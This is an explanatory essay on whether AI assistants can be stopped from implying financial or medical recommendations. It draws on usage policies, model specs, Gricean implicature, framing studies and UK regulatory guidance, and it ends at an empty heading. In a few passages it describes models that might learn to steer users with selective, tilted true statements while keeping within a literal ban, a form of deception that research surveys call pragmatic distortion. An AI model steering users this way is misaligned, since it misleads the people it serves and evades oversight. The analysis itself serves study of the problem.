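# Can a language model be barred from implying a recommendation without stating one?

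## What does a ban on recommendations forbid, and what does it leave open?

An advice ban forbids an AI assistant to give one kind of advice, such as recommending an investment, but lets it give information on the same subject. Companies apply these bans to assistants that run on language models, the text-generating programs behind products like ChatGPT and Claude. The bans are most common in finance, medicine and law, where bad advice can do serious damage or only licensed people may give advice. Some companies extend them to political opinions.

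A ban on recommendations forbids statements such as "you should choose the first option", but an answer can still recommend that option by favouring it throughout.

### Why companies want a ban

In finance, the main motive for banning recommendations is regulation. *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a study from the financial data company Bloomberg, explains that in the United States a firm's recommendations must suit the client and have a reasonable basis. A technology vendor that starts to act like an investment firm may also be regulated directly. An assistant that recommends nothing seems to avoid some of this regulation but not all of it, because brokers must keep their communications "fair and balanced" whether or not they recommend anything. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI safety benchmarks,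 accepts specialised advice from a model if it comes with a disclaimer, but the Bloomberg researchers note that this may not satisfy the rules for financial firms.

A ban on recommendations can shift liability without changing the model's output. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes the terms of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as a way of shifting the burden of a bad answer onto the user. The law firm Baker Donelson read OpenAI's October 2025 policy change the same way, telling clients in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* that people could still ask the model for legal, medical and financial advice.

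Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 system prompts* (2026), the instructions the company gives the model before a user's first message, limit what the model says about medicine and politics for different reasons. Anthropic warns that a small dosing error can do real harm to an infant, so it tells the model to report what is on the medicine's label and never to supply a number from memory. On contested political topics, the model may decline to share an opinion "to avoid influencing people".

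### Where companies put the rule

The outermost restriction is the developer's usage policy, a contract that binds the businesses and individuals who use the model. The developer enforces it more through warnings and suspended accounts than through the model's own behaviour. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* dates to 12 November 2026, covers "a personalized recommendation to buy, sell, hold, or allocate among specific investment products". A business may deliver such a recommendation if a qualified person reviews it first and the client learns that AI produced it. General information is exempt from these requirements unless it is applied to the individual's circumstances.

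OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, bar customers from building tools that give other people "tailored advice that requires a license" without a licensed professional's involvement. The next sentence forbids customers to "state or imply" that the AI holds professional credentials, but the rule on advice does not use the word "imply".

In training, the developer uses examples and ratings to adjust the model itself until it tends to answer in the approved way. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) publicly describes the behaviour the company aims for. Under the October 2025 version, the model should give users information "without providing definitive advice" on legal, medical and financial matters. OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, but its *Model Release Notes* (2026) list no change to this rule.

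The worked examples in OpenAI's Model Spec show more clearly than the rule what an assistant may imply. In one, a user asks whether to buy stock in Acme, and OpenAI marks a bare refusal as a violation. In the compliant answer, the assistant declines to give direct financial advice but offers to lay out the case for and against Acme. It also remarks that broad index funds serve most people's goals better than individual stocks do, which is a fairly strong hint not to buy Acme.

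The distinction is even finer in the medical example, where a user gets dizzy on standing up. Telling the user "You have orthostatic hypotension" (a sudden drop in blood pressure) is a violation. The model may explain that dizziness has many possible causes and that dizziness after standing up suddenly is "typically the result of orthostatic hypotension". The second answer is better medicine because it leaves room for other causes and tells the user when to see a doctor, but it also leads most readers to the same diagnosis.

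A company can also write the ban into the system prompt, which is the easiest method because it takes one sentence and no retraining. For questions such as whether to make a trade, Anthropic tells Claude Opus 4.6 to provide facts "rather than confident recommendations", and the same sentence appears in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). It is unclear whether this forbids all recommendations or still allows tentative ones. Outsiders can argue about the wording because Anthropic publishes it, but not all of the prompt is public. The programmer Simon Willison asked the model about a tool that the public text no longer mentions and found that other parts of the prompt remain unpublished (*Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, 2026). A bank that builds on such a model adds its own instructions, which its customers will not normally see.

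The last layer is a filter, a separate classifier that reads the user's message, the model's reply or both, and blocks or flags forbidden categories. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of 34,248 samples, built at NVIDIA, for training such filters. The team's filter is a small language model that receives a written safety policy, rates the user's side and the model's side of the conversation as safe or unsafe, and lists the categories that any unsafe material falls under. Since the policy is plain text, an operator can add a category by writing a paragraph. The team tried this with Financial Advice, Legal Advice and Medical Advice, none of which had been in the policy used for training.

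For example, the "Should not" list in their Financial Advice category includes recommendations "tailored to an individual's specific financial situation or goals", promotion of high-risk or unregistered schemes, false or misleading information about products, and phishing. The "Can" list includes general information about investing, educational material, and discussion of financial products "in a general and neutral manner".

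The category's three sample violations are a call to put everything into Dogecoin, a cryptocurrency; a promise of a guaranteed 20% a month from an unregistered hedge fund; and advice to forget diversification and buy tech stocks. All three are recognizable without a definition, but they don't clarify the word "neutral", which the category leaves undefined. Any less blatant case will depend on what that word means.

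### A saver, two funds and four true answers

Suppose a saver asks a bank's assistant whether to move £10,000 from Fund A to Fund B. The bank has told the assistant never to recommend products, which is stricter than either developer's policy. Fund A charges 0.9% a year, Fund B charges 0.2%, and leaving Fund A costs £150. Fund A is half bonds, which usually swing less in value than shares, and Fund B is all shares.

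The assistant could reply with an even table:

| | Stay in Fund A | Move to Fund B |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly charge on £10,000 | £90 (0.9%) | £20 (0.2%) |
| One-off cost | None | £150 |
| What the fund holds | Half bonds | All shares |

It could open with the saving:

> Moving to Fund B would save you £70 a year in charges. Leaving Fund A costs £150. Fund A is half bonds and Fund B is all shares.

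It could turn the exit cost into a payback period:

> Leaving Fund A costs £150, but Fund B's lower charge makes up for that in just over two years. Fund A is half bonds and Fund B is all shares.

Or it could mention other customers:

> Fund A charges 0.9% and Fund B charges 0.2%. Leaving Fund A costs £150. Fund A is half bonds and Fund B is all shares. People in your position often switch.

Every statement here is true, assuming the bank's records support the one about other customers and the balance stays near £10,000. (The payback period is £150 divided by £70, or about 2.1 years.) None of the four answers contains a recommendation.

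The answers are plainly different, though. "Pays for itself" presents the £150 as an investment that pays off, but it counts only charges. If Fund B returned one percentage point less than Fund A in a given year, the saver would be £100 worse off as a result, which is more than the year's saving in charges. The difference between bonds and shares probably matters most to the decision, but it comes last in the payback answer, without a figure.

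Under the Aegis text, the table looks safe. The payback answer is harder to place. It is not obviously a tailored recommendation, so it does not belong on the "Should not" list, but few people would call it neutral, so it does not fit easily on the "Can" list either. The category has no provision for answers in between. A strict operator might call it "misleading information", but would then have to argue that true statements can mislead when taken together, an argument financial law has long dealt with for human advisers. The answer about other customers comes closest to being "tailored", because it says "in your position", but on its face it only reports what other people did.

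Anthropic's wording also doesn't settle whether any of these answers is a recommendation to sell Fund A. The table, the answer that opens with the saving and the payback answer all apply the charges to this saver's £10,000. The answer about other customers gives only percentages and the exit cost, but it ties them to the saver with "in your position", so it isn't purely general information either.

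### Three things "implied" could mean

Changing the rule so that the assistant may not recommend a product "expressly or by implication" helps only once someone has decided what an implication is, and there are at least three possible definitions.

An implied recommendation can be defined by the speaker's intent, the audience's understanding, or the effect on people's choices. On the first definition, an answer implies a recommendation if whoever produced it meant to convey one. This is hard to apply to a language model because people disagree about whether a model means anything at all. A practical substitute is to ask what the company using the model intended, for example whether a bank wanted savers to move their money. On the second definition, an answer implies a recommendation if a reasonable recipient would take it as favouring an option, although no sentence says so. This is the ordinary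 sense of the phrase and the closest to the legal tests. On the third, an answer implies a recommendation if it changes what people choose.

What a speaker intends can easily differ from what the audience hears. Suppose the bank earns more from Fund B and has instructed its assistant to make the low charge easy to notice. The assistant produces the even table, and no reasonable saver hears a recommendation in it. The ban has held if it covers only what savers hear, but it has failed if it also covers what the bank intends. Now suppose a bank has no stake in the matter, and its assistant writes "pays for itself in just over two years" because people commonly write about upfront costs that way. A reasonable saver may well hear that switching is worth it, even though nobody intended to suggest that.

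Results don't reliably follow either of the other two. Savers might move a lot of money after seeing the table simply because they had never seen £90 next to £20. The line about other customers might strike everyone as a sales pitch and persuade nobody.

The evidence needed to check whether a ban works depends on which meaning is chosen. To learn what the bank intended, an auditor would read its instructions to the model. To learn what savers infer, a researcher would show them the answers and ask which fund the assistant seems to prefer. To measure the effect on savers' choices, a researcher would run an experiment that randomly assigns people different answers and counts how many in each group switch funds. A company could pass one check, fail another, and still truthfully say the ban works.

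Existing rules mix these meanings, with little sign that anyone chose between them. OpenAI's clause on credentials is most naturally about what a customer would understand. Anthropic's caution on politics is about results, since its stated purpose is to avoid influencing people. In the Aegis category for medical advice, Ghosh and colleagues bar information that "could be used to self-diagnose or self-treat". That test depends on what the reader might do with the information and, read strictly, would rule out much of any medical encyclopaedia. Their financial category has no equivalent test.

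### Direction and tilt

Whichever meaning one picks, an answer can favour an option because of the facts, because of how it presents them, or both. The direction of an answer is the option it favours as a whole, for whatever reason. Its tilt is the part of that favouring that comes from the presentation.

In the payback answer, counting only charges, a saver who moves to Fund B is £80 behind after one year, £10 behind after two and £60 ahead after three. The model could fairly describe those figures as "That pays for itself in just over two years" or as "after two years you would still be £10 out of pocket". The two sentences rest on the same arithmetic and differ only in tilt, with the first favouring the move and the second favouring staying.

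An answer can also have direction without tilt. If both funds in the example held the same investments and leaving Fund A were free, even the plainest table would favour Fund B, and only hiding the charges would prevent that. A ban on direction would therefore forbid a great deal of useful information, while a ban on tilt would forbid less but be harder to enforce, because someone has to specify what an untilted answer would look like.

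OpenAI's Acme answer has direction because it points away from the stock. Most of that seems to come from the claim about index funds rather than from clever presentation, though it could count as tilt if the model had left out equally relevant facts in Acme's favour. OpenAI evidently tolerates such direction in a section about not giving advice, but it addresses tilt elsewhere. According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*, the February 2025 version barred the model from steering users by selectively emphasising or omitting perspectives. Maginative's examples are climate policy and taxation. The same principle would rule out an answer that put the £70 saving first and the risk of an all-share fund last, but a bank that writes only "do not recommend products" has no such rule.

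## How can a speaker recommend something without saying so?

A saver who reads that Fund B's lower charge makes up for the exit cost "in just over two years" will probably conclude that switching is a good idea, although the assistant never said so. The philosopher Paul Grice gave the standard account of how listeners make such inferences in *Logic and Conversation* (1975).

### From a payback period to "you should switch"

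In one of Grice's examples, someone asks how a mutual friend is getting on in a new job at a bank. Another person replies that he's doing quite well, likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The last remark literally means only that the friend has stayed out of prison, but the listener looks for a reason to mention it and may decide that the friend is the type to be tempted by other people's money. Grice called a meaning conveyed this way an implicature.

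Listeners look for a reason because they assume the speaker is cooperating, which for Grice meant contributing what the purpose of the conversation calls for. Grice divided this cooperative principle into four groups of maxims, and the saver can use each group to infer what the speaker implies.

| Maxims | What the saver expects | What the saver may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | As much information as the decision needs, and no more | The difference between bonds and shares gets no figure, so it can't matter much |
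| Quality | True statements with adequate evidence | The bank really has records of people switching |
| Relation | Relevant facts | The assistant mentions other customers because their choice is a good guide |
| Manner | A clear, brief and orderly answer | The £70 saving comes first because it is the main point |

Grice's recipe for working out an implicature, which the course handout *Grice's System* reproduces, starts from the speaker's words and the assumption of cooperation, then looks for a belief that would make sense of the remark. Applied to the payback answer, it goes roughly like this:

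1. The saver asked whether to move the money, and the assistant replied that the lower charge makes up for the exit cost in just over two years.
2. The saver has no reason to think that the assistant isn't trying to help.
3. A payback period would be a strange thing to offer if the assistant's view were that the saver should stay. It makes sense if the exit cost is the main obstacle and two years is a short wait.
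4. The assistant could expect the saver to reason this way, and added nothing to prevent it.
5. So the assistant must mean that the saver should switch.

The implied recommendation depends mostly on the third step, which the saver's question makes easy. Grice wrote the maxims as if people talked only to exchange information, but added that they should also cover talk meant to influence what others do. Asking "should I move my money?" makes that decision the purpose of the conversation, so every fact in the reply looks like a reason for or against moving. The same payback figure in a general leaflet about fund charges would be a much weaker hint.

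Some implicatures depend less on the situation because they come from the ordinary meaning of a word. Grice's example is "therefore" in "He is an Englishman; he is, therefore, brave". Similarly, "but" in the payback answer presents the £150 as an objection that the lower charge overcomes. If the assistant wrote "Fund B would save you £70 a year, but leaving Fund A costs £150", the exit cost would become the objection to switching, and the sentence would tend to suggest staying.

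Grice also described speakers who opt out of cooperating, for instance by saying that their lips are sealed. An assistant under an advice ban opts out only partly, because it declines to recommend a fund but then presents selected facts. The saver still has good reason to treat those facts as the relevant ones.

### Why "this is not advice" may not help

A speaker can normally cancel a conversational implicature. For example, saying that something looks red to you tends to suggest doubt about whether it is red, but you can remove that suggestion by adding that you don't mean to imply any doubt, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* explains.

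Whatever its legal effect, adding "this is not advice" to the payback answer is a poor way for a bank to cancel the implied recommendation, because the sentence is about the reply rather than the funds. The saver can accept that the reply isn't advice and still believe that the assistant favours Fund B. A better attempt would be "I don't mean that you should switch, because the payback figure leaves out the difference in risk". Even that might stop working if the next paragraph went back to the savings on charges, since each one-sided fact gives the saver another reason to draw the same conclusion.

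The evidence on denials is mixed. Bonalumi, Bumin and colleagues (2023), in *Communication and deniability*, gave 752 people short stories in which a speaker's words invited a false conclusion. In one, Tommy says he went to the laundry room, and Thelma gathers that he was doing his laundry, when he was with another student. Some readers then saw Tommy explain that he only meant he was helping the other student use the washing machine. They were more willing to accept this as his original meaning than readers who saw no denial, and whether Tommy had a motive to mislead made no detectable difference.

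That is encouraging for disclaimers, but Tommy's denial identified the mistaken conclusion and replaced it with another meaning, while "This is not advice" does neither. Denials can also leave the original suggestion in place. *There was not, they did not*, a study of how people remember negated statements, recounts an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Wegner in which people read newspaper headlines about strangers. A headline reporting that a man was *not* linked with the Mafia left a worse impression of him than a neutral headline did. An accusation of crime is very different from a bank's small print, so this is weak evidence about disclaimers.

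### What a choice of words gives away

Sher and McKenzie (2006) argued in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* that two logically equivalent descriptions can still give a listener different information. Psychologists had long treated framing effects as mistakes, because a rational patient should respond in the same way to "80% survive" and "20% die" if both describe the same treatment. Sher and McKenzie proposed a stricter standard than logical equivalence, called information equivalence, which two frames meet only if the listener can infer nothing relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice between them.

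In *Framing Effects and Rationality*, Sher and McKenzie describe testing this with dice. Some participants received a die with five black sides and one white, and others received a die with five white sides and one black. The researchers had secretly weighted the dice so that the results would vary. After six rolls, each participant described the outcome. When black and white had each come up three times, 83% of the people whose die had one black side reported the number of blacks, compared with 36% of those whose die had five. People tended to mention whichever colour had come up more often than they expected.

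Listeners pick up on this habit without much thought. In another experiment, researchers gave participants a full cup and an empty one, and asked them to pour water from one to the other and then set out either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup". Those asked for a half-empty cup were more likely to choose the one that had started full. Questionnaires afterwards showed that the participants had not worked out the purpose of the experiment.

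A speaker's opinion affects the choice of frame too. Participants who read about a brilliant research team were much more likely to describe it by its success rate than participants who read about a hopeless team with the same rate. In another experiment, people read about two programmes for a disease expected to kill 600. One would certainly save 200 people while 400 died, and the other was a gamble with the same average result. Participants chose a programme and then described both to an imaginary committee, without being asked to persuade it. Of those who preferred the certain option, 81% described that option's outcome as lives saved, against 48% of those who preferred the gamble. Sher and McKenzie regard this last result as preliminary, but they conclude that a favourable frame amounts to an "implicit recommendation".

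All four of the bank's answers, including the table, contain a frame of this kind. They describe Fund A as half bonds, though "half shares" would be equally true if the fund holds nothing else. If savers interpret frames about funds the way the participants interpreted frames about cups, "half bonds" suggests to them that the bonds are unusual and that an all-share fund is the norm. This could help or hurt Fund A, depending on whether the saver thinks of bonds as safe or dull.

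The order of a comparison can have a similar effect. "Girls are just as good as boys at math" is egalitarian, but it makes boys the standard. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, gave 597 people a report on equal test results, worded with either boys or girls as the standard, and asked which sex was naturally better at math. Among the 29% who did not cite the comparisons as an influence on their answer, 77% chose boys when boys were the standard and 35% did when girls were. Among the rest, the figures were 51% and 29%.

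People who were better at inferring a writer's beliefs from such sentences were also more likely to choose the group that the sentence made the standard, which suggests that careful readers are not safe from the effect. Recognising the influence of the wording weakened the effect only when the comparison involved a stereotype that readers might want to reject. Few people have such an objection to a sentence like "Fund B is as well run as Fund A", which makes Fund A the standard.

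A default, the option that applies if people do nothing, can also act as a recommendation. In *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults* (2006), Craig McKenzie, Michael Liersch and Stacey Finkelstein found that people treat defaults for organ donation and retirement saving as a sign of what the policymaker recommends. A bank's assistant would set a default if it ended the payback answer with "I'll start the transfer to Fund B unless you'd rather stay".

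Hedging works through the maxim of Quantity. A speaker who uses a weaker word when a stronger one is available suggests that the stronger one would be false or unsupported. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) includes an example from recorded phone calls, in which "Some places nail them for tax" conveys that not all places do. Similarly, "Fund B will cut your charges, and Fund A may fall less in a bad year" presents Fund B's advantage as certain and Fund A's as only possible.

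That hedge is honest, because the bank knows its charges but not what markets will do. It gives the answer direction but arguably no tilt. The assistant tilts an answer when it hedges unequally about equally uncertain things, as in "Fund B should grow faster over time, though some people think Fund A might be a little steadier".

### The reasoning as arithmetic

The rational speech act model turns Grice's account into a calculation. In its simplest form, a listener's belief in some state of the world, after hearing a remark, is proportional to the belief beforehand multiplied by the probability that a speaker would make that remark if the state were true:

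P(state | remark) ∝ P(state) × P(remark | state)

*A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) illustrates it with a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. A speaker has one of these in mind and can use only one word to identify it. If the speaker says "blue", a literal listener would give each blue object a 50% chance. A more thoughtful listener notices that a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle", which leaves no doubt.

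Suppose speakers choose each word in proportion to the chance that it leads a literal listener to the right object. For the blue circle, "circle" works every time and "blue" half the time, so speakers choose "blue" one time in three. For the blue square, "blue" and "square" each work half the time, so speakers choose "blue" one time in two. The thoughtful listener who hears "blue" therefore favours the square by odds of 1/2 to 1/3, which is a 60% chance.

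The saver's problem has the same structure. An answer might open with the saving, go on to the payback period and end with a disclaimer. The saver starts with no idea whether the assistant favours Fund B. The calculation might go as follows, with invented probabilities for each feature.

| Feature of the answer | Probability if the assistant favours Fund B | Probability if it doesn't | Saver's belief that it favours Fund B |
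|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 50% |
| It gives a payback period | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| It opens with the saving | 50% | 25% | 86% |
| It adds "this is not advice" | 100% | 100% | 86% |

An assistant that favours Fund B is three times as likely to mention the payback period as one that doesn't, so even odds become three to one. It is also twice as likely to open with the saving, which raises the odds to six to one if the two features are independent. If they usually occur together, the second adds less. Neither feature proves much by itself, but together they leave the saver fairly confident that the assistant favours Fund B.

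The disclaimer changes nothing because the bank attaches it to every answer, whichever fund the assistant favours, so it gives the saver no information about the funds. A disclaimer that appeared only when the assistant had no preference would be far more informative. An implicature can disappear for the same reason. If the saver knew that the assistant gave a payback period in every answer about switching, whether or not the deal was good, including one would no longer be evidence of a preference, though the saver could still weigh the figure itself.

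### When a weak argument backfires

The model also explains damning with faint praise, in which an argument for an option can count against it. *The relationships between students' comprehension of conversational implicatures and their achievement* gives the example of a teacher who replies "I thought it was well-typed" when a colleague asks about a student's paper. If the paper had any better qualities, the teacher would presumably have mentioned them.

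Weak evidence for a claim can make people believe the claim less, which psychologists call the weak evidence effect. *Perceiving Speaker's Certainty* describes an earlier experiment in which people judged how likely a public policy was to succeed. Those who had read a weak piece of supporting evidence rated success as less likely than those who had read none, although people who judged the evidence by itself considered it supportive.

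Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), in *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect*, traced the effect to what listeners expect from the speaker. In their Stick Contest, 723 participants judged whether five hidden sticks, each between one and nine inches long, averaged more or less than five inches. A contestant who could see all the sticks revealed one of them. Some participants saw a contestant who would win a reward if they decided "longer", and others saw one with the opposite incentive. A six-inch stick is mild evidence for "longer", but when a contestant who wants that answer reveals it, it also suggests that the contestant had nothing longer to show.

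Before judging, the participants said which stick they expected a contestant to choose. Two-thirds expected the strongest evidence available. Weak evidence backfired with this group, whose average judgment was 34.7 on a scale where 50 is neutral and higher numbers favour the contestant's side. The other third, who didn't necessarily expect the strongest stick first, averaged 50.1.

Suppose the bank tries to balance the payback answer by adding that Fund A's statements are easy to read. A reviewer counting points would now find one for each fund. But a saver who assumes the assistant is giving the best case for each fund would conclude that there is hardly any case for Fund A, so the added sentence would make the tilt worse. In fact, the assistant has left out the obvious case for Fund A, the steadiness of bonds. The smaller group in the Stick Contest suggests that a saver who thought the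 assistant was just listing facts as they came up might not draw that conclusion.

Padding the case for the favoured option can also hurt it. *The paradox of argument strength* reports experiments on attitudes to railway construction, a renovation and a full-body health check, in which adding clearly weak arguments to a strong one made it less persuasive. So an assistant that wanted to recommend Fund B without saying so might do better to mention only the £70 saving.

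### Why anyone would hint

Grice assumed that speakers cooperate, but people also hint when they worry about the consequences of speaking plainly. Pinker, Nowak and Lee (2008), in *The logic of indirect speech*, analyse a driver who wants to bribe a police officer but doesn't know whether the officer is honest. The driver can stay silent, offer money openly, or say something like "maybe the best thing would be to take care of it here". A corrupt officer will take the hint, and an honest one will probably recognise it too but couldn't prove bribery in court.

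Suppose, for illustration, that a ticket costs $200, a bribe costs $50, an arrest costs the equivalent of $5,000, and half of all officers are honest. A driver who says nothing always pays $200. Openly offering a bribe costs $50 with a corrupt officer and $5,000 with an honest one, an average of $2,525. Hinting at a bribe costs $50 with a corrupt officer and $200 with an honest one, an average of $125.

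This result depends on the honest officer needing a clearer statement before making an arrest than the corrupt officer needs before taking the money. The honest officer is more cautious partly because innocent drivers sometimes say the same things, so an arrest might be a mistake. In the simplest version of the model, where both officers respond to directness in the same way and in proportion to it, hinting is never the best choice.

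A ban on stated recommendations creates this kind of gap because the saver, like the corrupt officer, acts on a hint, while the compliance department acts only on an explicit recommendation. A bank that wants to move customers into Fund B therefore has a reason to prefer the payback answer to both the table and an open recommendation. Extending the ban to implications would narrow the gap, but compliance staff would then face the honest officer's difficulty, since many people write "pays for itself" without trying to sell anything. Training could also plausibly push a model towards hints, even if nobody intends it, when the developer rewards the model for helping people decide and penalises it only for saying "choose Fund B".

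Deniability doesn't necessarily protect a speaker's reputation. In another experiment by Bonalumi and colleagues, 507 people read the same kind of story and rated how much they would blame the speaker for misleading them. The speaker's denial had no significant effect on the ratings, but a motive to mislead multiplied the odds of a harsher rating by about 1.9. Customers who learn that the bank earns more from Fund B may well blame the bank for the payback answer, even if they accept that the assistant never recommended anything.

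### How well models grasp implications

A language model can produce an implicature without understanding it, because the reader draws the inference. But to avoid one on purpose, the model has to recognise what a reader would infer from its answer. Recent tests suggest that models do this unevenly.

Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues collected 271 implicatures, each with a follow-up remark that cancels it. In one, a speaker says "We're close to the golf course", which implies that the family plays golf near home, and then adds that the house is taking up their time. The models had to judge whether the implied belief was true, before and after the follow-up. On short invented dialogues, the best model, GPT-5.4 with its reasoning mode on, recognised 81% of the implicatures, while people recognised 91%. On real phone conversations, the best model was Llama 3.3 70B, which scored 60%, while people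 scored 78%. The other leading models in the comparison did worse than chance on these conversations.

The comparison probably favors the humans, because people passed an item if their ratings of the implied belief were above their own average, whereas a model had to prefer "true" to "false". Some of the models' successes are also doubtful. Two models got every "some, so not all" item right without seeing the sentence that was supposed to carry the implicature, so they could have been relying on what is usually true.

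Cancellation bears more directly on disclaimers. The researchers counted how often a model both recognised an implicature and lowered its belief in it after a follow-up meant to cancel it. On the phone conversations, the best model did both 40% of the time and people 72%. Blunt denials of the form "I'm not saying that..." worked better than the natural follow-ups, but for most kinds of implicature the models still failed to lower their belief in some cases. A model with this weakness would judge poorly whether its own disclaimer had worked.

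Earlier tests mostly found that models took indirect remarks too literally. *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) found that models now often read too much into them. The test keeps a question fixed and changes the situation around it. For example, when a timid guest asks a host sitting by a draughty window "Don't you feel cold?", the question can be a request to close the window. The model has to pick that reading from five options, the rest of which would fit other situations. On 400 hard items, twelve models scored between 45% and 67%, while people averaged 88%. When an older sibling offered to carry a struggling younger one's shopping, one model interpreted the remark as "You clearly can't handle that by yourself" rather than as a simple offer of help. The selection of items partly explains the gap, because the researchers chose many of the hard ones for disagreement between people and the model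 that wrote them.

Either mistake would be a problem for the bank's assistant. A model that reads too literally would approve the payback answer as plain arithmetic, and one that reads too much into text might see a sales pitch in the table. Arai and Ren also found that models were better at inventing a situation in which a question carries a given implication than at identifying the implication afterwards. If that carries over to financial answers, a model could write a hint and then miss it when checking its own draft.

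Both tests used models that newer ones have since replaced, and better prompting also helps. In *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (2026), language models chose the intended meaning more accurately when they first had to explain the speaker's wording using Grice's maxims. The saver's five steps follow roughly the same reasoning.

Much less is known about how often models mislead people with true statements. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this "pragmatic distortion" and includes misleading framing, selective emphasis and implicature. Of the 50 benchmarks it surveys on deception by language models, all test for false statements, nine test for omissions, and only three touch on pragmatic distortion, none as the main subject. A developer could run the bank's assistant through all 50 and still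 not know whether it tends to write payback answers.

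## When does the law treat information as an implied recommendation?

Salespeople persuaded customers with true facts long before language models existed, so financial regulators have had to work out when facts amount to a recommendation. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which licenses and supervises financial firms, has published some of the most detailed guidance. Its Perimeter Guidance Manual (PERG) explains which activities need a licence. The manual is the FCA's reading of the law, and a court could disagree.

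### How facts become advice

The FCA's *PERG 8.28 Advice or information* distinguishes advice, which contains an element of opinion, from information, which consists of facts and figures. Lists of share prices, explanations of an investment's terms and comparisons of the benefits and risks of two investments are often just information. They don't become advice merely because a customer relies on them to decide.

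A firm can turn facts into advice by commenting on what they mean for the customer's decision. Facts given without comment can also be advice if the firm chooses them through "a process of selection involving a value judgment" and they tend to influence the decision as a result. The FCA's example is information provided "on a selected, rather than balanced, basis".

This covers much of what makes an answer tilted. The payback answer gives a figure for the charges but not for the difference in risk, and a regulator could reasonably call that selection. The answer that opens with the £70 saving is harder to classify, because it gives roughly the same facts as the even table in a different order, and the FCA's example is about which facts a firm provides. But the FCA also thinks that any significant "evaluation, value judgment or persuasion" probably turns a communication into advice, and putting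 the saving first could count as persuasion.

To decide a doubtful case, the FCA imagines an impartial observer who knows the rules, the context, the timing and what passed between the firm and the customer. The firm has probably given advice if this observer would conclude that the customer could reasonably have understood the communication as advice. The FCA also considers whether the communication was objectively likely to influence a decision to buy or sell. The test doesn't require proof of what the firm intended, so it is easier to apply to a language model.

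Whether a reply counts as advice depends on the customer's question as well as the reply itself. If an investor asks for a recommendation, the FCA regards any response as likely to be advice. The saver's question comes very close to asking for one, so even the plain table might be advice. On Grice's account, too, what a reply implies depends partly on the question it answers.

"Likely" means the bank's table could still count as information, since the saver's question is only one factor. If the saver had asked only what each fund charges, the same table would probably be information, especially if the bank had made clear that it doesn't give advice. A company that reviews its assistant's answers without the questions therefore can't apply the FCA's test.

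Leaving the final choice to the customer does little to stop a statement from counting as advice. In the FCA's view, a firm that calls an investment "a very good buy" is giving advice even if it adds that the decision is the customer's, or that it can't say more because it doesn't know the customer's finances.

### When advice becomes personal

In the UK, an unauthorised firm has less freedom to imply a recommendation than an authorised one. If a firm holds the right authorisation, only a personal recommendation counts as regulated investment advice, although the firm's other duties to customers still apply. For everyone else, advice is regulated if it meets the broader test in PERG 8.28 and concerns the merits of buying or selling a particular investment.

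Under the FCA's *PERG 8.30B Personal recommendations*, a recommendation is personal if the firm presents it as suitable for the customer or bases it on the customer's circumstances. It must also concern a particular investment, and the firm must not have issued it exclusively to the public.

A firm can make a personal recommendation without saying that the investment is suitable. One of the FCA's examples of an implicit personal recommendation is a list of investments with one highlighted by the phrase "people like you tend to buy this product". The bank's fourth answer, "People in your position often switch", is almost the same sentence, so under this guidance it is probably a personal recommendation to move to Fund B.

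The payback answer is less certain. It uses the saver's £10,000 balance, and a person's circumstances can include financial facts as well as goals and attitudes to risk. Whether using the balance in a calculation counts as considering the saver's circumstances probably depends on the rest of the conversation. The FCA looks at what information the firm collected, how it asked for it, and whether the customer could reasonably expect the firm to use it. A customer who gave a bank details for a mortgage can't assume the bank will use them when the customer later buys shares through its website without advice. A saver who told the assistant about their retirement plans two minutes earlier has much more reason to think the answer takes those plans into account.

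The FCA counts a recommendation as personal if the firm presents it as based on the customer's circumstances, even if the firm ignored them. A regulator would therefore not need to find out which parts of a conversation influenced a model's answer.

Whether information counts as a recommendation can also depend on how it is delivered. In one of the FCA's worked examples, a firm replaces a fund on its "Best Buy" list because of persistent underperformance, and writes to tell every customer who holds the old fund. The letter is a personal recommendation, but announcing the same change in a general newsletter on the firm's website is not, even though some readers hold the fund. A chatbot's answer resembles the letter because only the user receives it.

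### Filters and rankings

The FCA comes closest to describing an AI assistant in its guidance on website tools. PERG 8.30A covers the questions a firm asks before a sale, including decision trees and filters, and the FCA's worked examples apply that guidance to particular designs.

| Tool on a firm's website | Regulated advice if the firm lacks the right authorisation? | Personal recommendation? |
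|---|---|---|
| Filter by an objective category, such as UK share funds | Unlikely | No |
| Filter by the firm's own risk ratings | Likely | No |
| Ranking by an outside company's value rating, which the firm doesn't endorse | Unlikely | No |
| Ranking by the firm's own "good value" rating | Likely | No |
| Filter that uses the customer's age, family, wealth and plans | Likely | Likely |

The firm's own value rating is probably advice, because the FCA considers the words "good value" implicit advice on the merits of buying. The phrase "pays for itself" could count as advice for the same reason.

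A filter based on the firm's risk ratings is not personal because it works like an index. The firm could print its low-risk and high-risk funds as two lists, and nobody would think the lists took the reader's circumstances into account. For the same reason, the firm has to show every product it sells in the category the customer picks. The argument fails if the customer's answers interact in more complicated ways, or if the firm also suggests what share of the money to put in each fund.

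A language model's shortlist would be hard to defend as an index. The model has no fixed list for each kind of customer and can combine anything the saver has mentioned, so two people with the same appetite for risk may get different funds in a different order. If the saver has described their age, family and plans, the shortlist looks much more like the last row of the table than the first. But the FCA wrote most of this guidance in 2018 and has not published a worked example of a chatbot that writes its own answers.

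### What a disclaimer can do in law

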